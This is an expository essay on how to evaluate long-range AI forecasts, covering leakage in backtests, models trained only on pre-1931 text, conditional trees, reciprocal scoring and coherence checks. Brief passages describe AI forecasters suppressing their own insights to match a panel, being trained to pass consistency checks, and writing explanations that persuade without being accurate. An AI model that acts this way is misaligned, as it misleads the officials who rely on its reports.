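If the official tells a current model to ignore everything after 2006, the model may still use later information. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested a similar instruction in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, without web access. They asked it to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on a given day between January 2014 and February 2015, and to name the latest month for which each of 13 economic indicators had been published. On 20.2% of the days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figures were still unpublished.

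The model seemed to follow the instruction but have too imprecise a memory of who knew what, and when, since it usually got the date wrong by only a few days. When Crane and colleagues asked it to forecast the economy one quarter ahead from a past date, it did about as well as professional forecasters at the time, and often slightly better. The scores can't show whether this was skill or memory. Crane and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a model looked for business risks in company calls from before the pandemic and sometimes included Covid.

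The choice of questions can give away answers even when later documents are hidden from the model. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be "no", because a "yes" could not have been recorded until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

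FABench breaks this rule. Some of its deadlines are as late as the end of December, yet every question had been settled by mid-September. When a question about whether something will happen by December is settled by September, it is usually because the thing has happened. This may be one reason 62% of the answers were "yes". The systems were not told when the test took place, but a developer who tuned a system on such questions would teach it to expect events too often. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible.

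A subtler leak comes from how search engines rank pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The results were heavily about American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Even if the pages are old, their ranking reflects what became important later. FABench's archive avoids this by ranking pages using only text from before the forecast date. The archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement from research, which is good evidence that leaks do not explain most of it.

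Even a developer's stated cutoff for a model's training data may be unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They acknowledge that it might have inferred the date from earlier reports.

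### Models that have read only old text

A safer way to keep a model from learning about the future is to train it only on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In principle, Talkie could make forecasts from 1930 for 1950 or even 2020, and researchers could score them immediately.

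So far, Levine and colleagues have taken the simpler step of measuring how much later events surprise a language model. The model gives a probability to each successive piece of a text. A piece given a probability of one half adds one bit of surprise, and a piece given one eighth adds three. Dividing the total by the length of the text makes long and short descriptions comparable. Across nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*, average surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

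This suggests that Talkie has less information about the period after 1930, but it does not measure forecasting skill. Surprise scores depend on wording as well as foresight, so a sentence about a television broadcast might score high even if Talkie could have predicted the invention. The test also includes only events that happened, so a model that gave every imaginable war a low surprise score would look prescient. To measure how well a model distinguishes events that happen from those that don't, researchers would need to test it on both kinds, with a deadline and a probability for each.

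Talkie's conversational answers are little easier to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also warned of smouldering animosities in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan. Without a probability, there is no way to settle whether this was a terrible miss or a fair warning. Talkie also predicted that Europe would have a billion inhabitants by 2026, which is precise enough to score and clearly too high.

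Talkie's training data also included some information from after its cutoff date, such as Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This can happen because old books often carry later introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. If Talkie had predicted the war confidently, the official could not have been sure that it was a prediction rather than leaked information.

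Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their data more strictly for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff for its training text. A few later texts still got through. The model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the catalogue listed a long-running series under the year it began.

A bigger problem is that these models usually get the history before their cutoffs wrong. Luo and colleagues asked about historical events and required the correct year plus some correct detail. The best version of TypewriterLM met this standard for 6.2% of events before its cutoff, and Talkie met it for 34.5%. A model that can place so few events from before 1913 is not a promising forecaster of 1914. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting only as a possible future use.

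*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions as a writer of a given period would. Models trained on old text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to authentic answers, but commercial models did better at writing their own answers. So developers currently have to choose between a capable model whose training data covers later events and a weaker one whose data mostly doesn't. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Good forecasts from that model would be encouraging, but the official would be buying advice from a far more powerful system trained on different text.

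Models with later cutoffs would be more relevant to modern politics. Luo and colleagues cite model families that include one model for each cutoff year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Someone could run the official's twenty-year test on the 2006 model today, though it would be much smaller than the systems she might use.

### There is only one history

Even if developers overcame all these problems and built excellent models with any cutoff they liked, they would have only one twentieth century to test them on. If 50 of a thousand models predicted both world wars, those 50 might be better at forecasting international politics, or they might predict disasters more often than the rest. Testing more models would not show which explanation was right, and it would make it more likely that some model succeeded by luck, as happened in the simulated tournaments with 300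 contestants.

The 120 years to 2026 contain six separate twenty-year periods. Researchers can ask many questions about many countries in each period, but the answers are correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, each period provides at most 1/0.05 = 20 independent outcomes, however many questions researchers ask, so the six periods provide roughly 120 at most. This estimate is generous because it treats the periods as unrelated, although the Second World War grew partly out of the First. If one forecaster correctly gives events a 70% chance and a rival gives them 60%, it takes 139 outcomes on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster. If the correct forecast is 90% and the rival's is 50%, it takes only about eight.

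A backtest over many decades could therefore reveal very large long-range skill, if it exists, but probably not modest skill. Good scores also mean less once developers have adjusted their systems to do better on these six periods, and no one can supply a fresh set of periods.

Hindsight also shapes the questions in a backtest. Someone writing a test today for a model whose data ends in 1930 might ask whether any state would use an atomic bomb by 1950. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that in 1930, so the question is a hint. Backtests also don't remove ambiguity about outcomes. Historians have had decades to study the sanctions of the 1930s and can still disagree about whether a given set "worked".

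### Early signs of a distant event

The official could instead look for events in the next year or two that bear on the distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, introduces a method for finding them. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, then asks which earlier events would change that probability most. These events form the branches of a *conditional tree*. Researchers turn each event into a precise question, then ask forecasters how likely it is and how much it would change their forecast of the distant outcome.

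Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war within ten years at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the neighbouring state will withdraw from a border treaty within two years. If it does, she will raise her forecast of war to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. These forecasts are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

They also imply how strong a sign of war the withdrawal would be. Out of 100 possible futures, 10 contain a war, and 6 of those 10 (60%) also contain a withdrawal. Of the 90 without a war, 14 (about 16%) contain a withdrawal. A withdrawal is therefore 0.60/0.156 ≈ 3.9 times as likely in futures with a war as in those without one. Multiplying the original odds of war, 1 to 9, by 3.9 gives about 0.43 to 1, which is a probability of 30%.

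A good sign has to be reasonably likely as well as revealing. A declaration of war would answer the question, but the official cannot count on learning of one early. One way to account for both likelihood and informativeness is to calculate how much the adviser expects her Brier score to improve once she knows about the treaty. Her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 before she knows, and 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08 afterwards. Learning about the treaty therefore removes, on average, about 11% of her uncertainty about the war.

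McCaslin and colleagues rated questions by a similar percentage, with human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the distant outcome. They interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters to rate the questions. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the best 2030 question, on whether AI systems would do things like freeze a population's assets or restrict its movement on a large scale, removed only 3.6% of the uncertainty. The ratings are also shaky, since only eight people gave them and spent no more than a minute on each question.

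A tree can provide some feedback earlier. Suppose a rival agrees with the adviser about what a withdrawal would mean but thinks a withdrawal is 60% likely. His forecast of war is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, twice hers. They disagree about the war only because they disagree about the treaty, and within two years the official will have some evidence about which of them was right.

Scoring the treaty forecasts can't help if the forecasters disagree about how withdrawal affects the risk of war. Another rival might also put the chance of withdrawal at 20% but consider the treaty a formality with no bearing on war. If the neighbour withdraws, the adviser raises their forecast of war to 30%, while this rival stays at 10%. Both get the same score for the treaty, and the official still has to wait up to ten years for evidence about who is right on war. The percentages in the study also depend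 on an untested link, because they record how far the superforecasters expected to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether they do.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that needs no outcome. It divides forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and look for the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

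This could be used for the questions that are hardest to score, including causal ones. Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They asked them to assume that each policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed, to avoid confusing conditional forecasts with causal ones. The groups largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, and the researchers think the ranking holds up well in hindsight.

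The researchers had also tested the method on questions with real outcomes. Forecasters paid for predicting others' answers were about as accurate as those paid for predicting the outcomes, and both groups did better than one with no such incentive. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), notes that the first group had to predict superforecasters' answers. This gives people more reason to look for the truth than predicting the answers of people no better than themselves. The review also warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

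Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on a bad answer even without colluding. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once all three expect zero, none of them gains by answering differently. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her answer. That solves the problem of laziness, but all three could still work seriously and make the same mistake.

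Private knowledge is a more serious problem. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language few others know. Using it would move her forecast away from the other group's median, so she would score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

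This remedy fails if a machine can detect something that no human panel would find. Say the panel's median forecast of war is 10%, while the machine has good reasons for 40%. If it reports 40%, its squared gap from the panel is 0.09. If it reports 10%, the gap is zero. Reciprocal scoring would therefore reward a superhuman forecaster for leaving out the insights that made it superhuman. A panel of equally capable machines would avoid this, but if they had learned from much the same text, their agreement would be weak evidence, like that of the guru's disciples.

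In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to plans of one to five years, but think even such gains would be very valuable.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

A forecaster's answers can also be checked against each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on various shares. In one case, a model gave these probabilities, where a "typical move" is one standard deviation of the share's recent daily returns:

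| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The share falls by up to one typical move | 0.4000 |
| It stays level or rises by less than one typical move | 0.3833 |
| Either of the above | 0.8167 |

The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. Someone could exploit this by treating the probabilities as prices. She buys a bet that pays £1 on the first event for 40p and another on the second for 38.33p, and sells a £1 bet on the third for 81.67p. If either of the first two events happens, she collects £1 and pays out £1. If neither happens, no bet pays out. She keeps 3.34p whatever the share does. This set of bets is called a *Dutch book*, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

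We can tell that something is wrong here without waiting for the outcome. The true probabilities must fit together, so at least one of the three estimates is off by more than a percentage point. The same check works for forecasts of a war in 2046. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes an even simpler check, in which a forecaster gives the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%. The paper's measure is most sensitive to contradictions near 0% and 100%, which makes it useful for rare events.

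More coherent models also tended to be more accurate in Andrews and Sarkar's test. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, and ranking them by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (a correlation of 0.91). But irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the contradictions tenfold, and questions with more logical connections produced more of them. Strategic advice has many such connections, because a forecast of war has to fit with forecasts of alliances, trade and elections.

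The correlation might not hold if developers trained their models to pass the check. Contradictions prove that a forecaster has made a mistake, but consistency is only weak evidence of skill. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

A forecaster can pass this check and reciprocal scoring together and still be badly wrong. Suppose two AI systems have learned from the same optimistic books about a region:

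| Event | First system | Second system | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| War begins within five years | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| War first begins in years six to ten | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| War begins within ten years | 4% | 4% | 30% |

Each system's forecasts add up, and each system predicts the other's forecasts perfectly, yet both understate the risk by a factor of more than seven. These two checks compare forecasts only with other forecasts, so they cannot detect an error that all the forecasts share.

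### What could an official accept?

The official has to defend her decision to ministers who may dislike the forecast. She can explain a backtest fairly easily by showing them what the system was allowed to read, what it predicted and what happened. Sceptics can also rerun it with their own questions. A minister may be less impressed that a panel earned its reward by agreeing with another panel. A coherence check is easy to understand, but it only gives her grounds to reject a system.

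None of these gives her a record on questions like her own, so she may have to judge the forecast partly by the system's reasoning. There is a good argument that public forecasts on contested questions need reasons strong enough to persuade people who have staked their reputations on another answer, because those people can always reply that a record on elections and share prices does not carry over to their subject. Tournaments and markets reward only accuracy, which gives human forecasters little reason to explain themselves. An AI system could explain its forecasts with little effort. It could trace each claim to its source, state its assumptions, list the contrary evidence it looked for and failed to find, and answer objections from a second system set up to attack the forecast.

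A careful civil servant could catch some forecasting mistakes in an afternoon, without waiting for the outcome. Wang and colleagues found two kinds when they read their systems' research. Some systems had applied sound evidence to the wrong case, such as using the production schedule of one coin to forecast another. Others had given more weight to a launch date circulating on social media than to a newer official statement.

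But the official, like Goldman's novice, may find an argument persuasive without being able to tell whether it is right. She can check that a source exists and supports a claim, but may have no way to judge whether another country's cabinet will back down. If developers train systems to convince readers, the explanations may become more persuasive without the forecasts becoming more accurate.

Some errors would also go undetected even if the explanation were honest and well sourced. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, every published forecast of a film's opening weekend that the systems relied on was too high. The systems treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes, which was reasonable given the evidence they had. A critic could have pointed to those forecasts before the film opened, but could not have shown that they were right.
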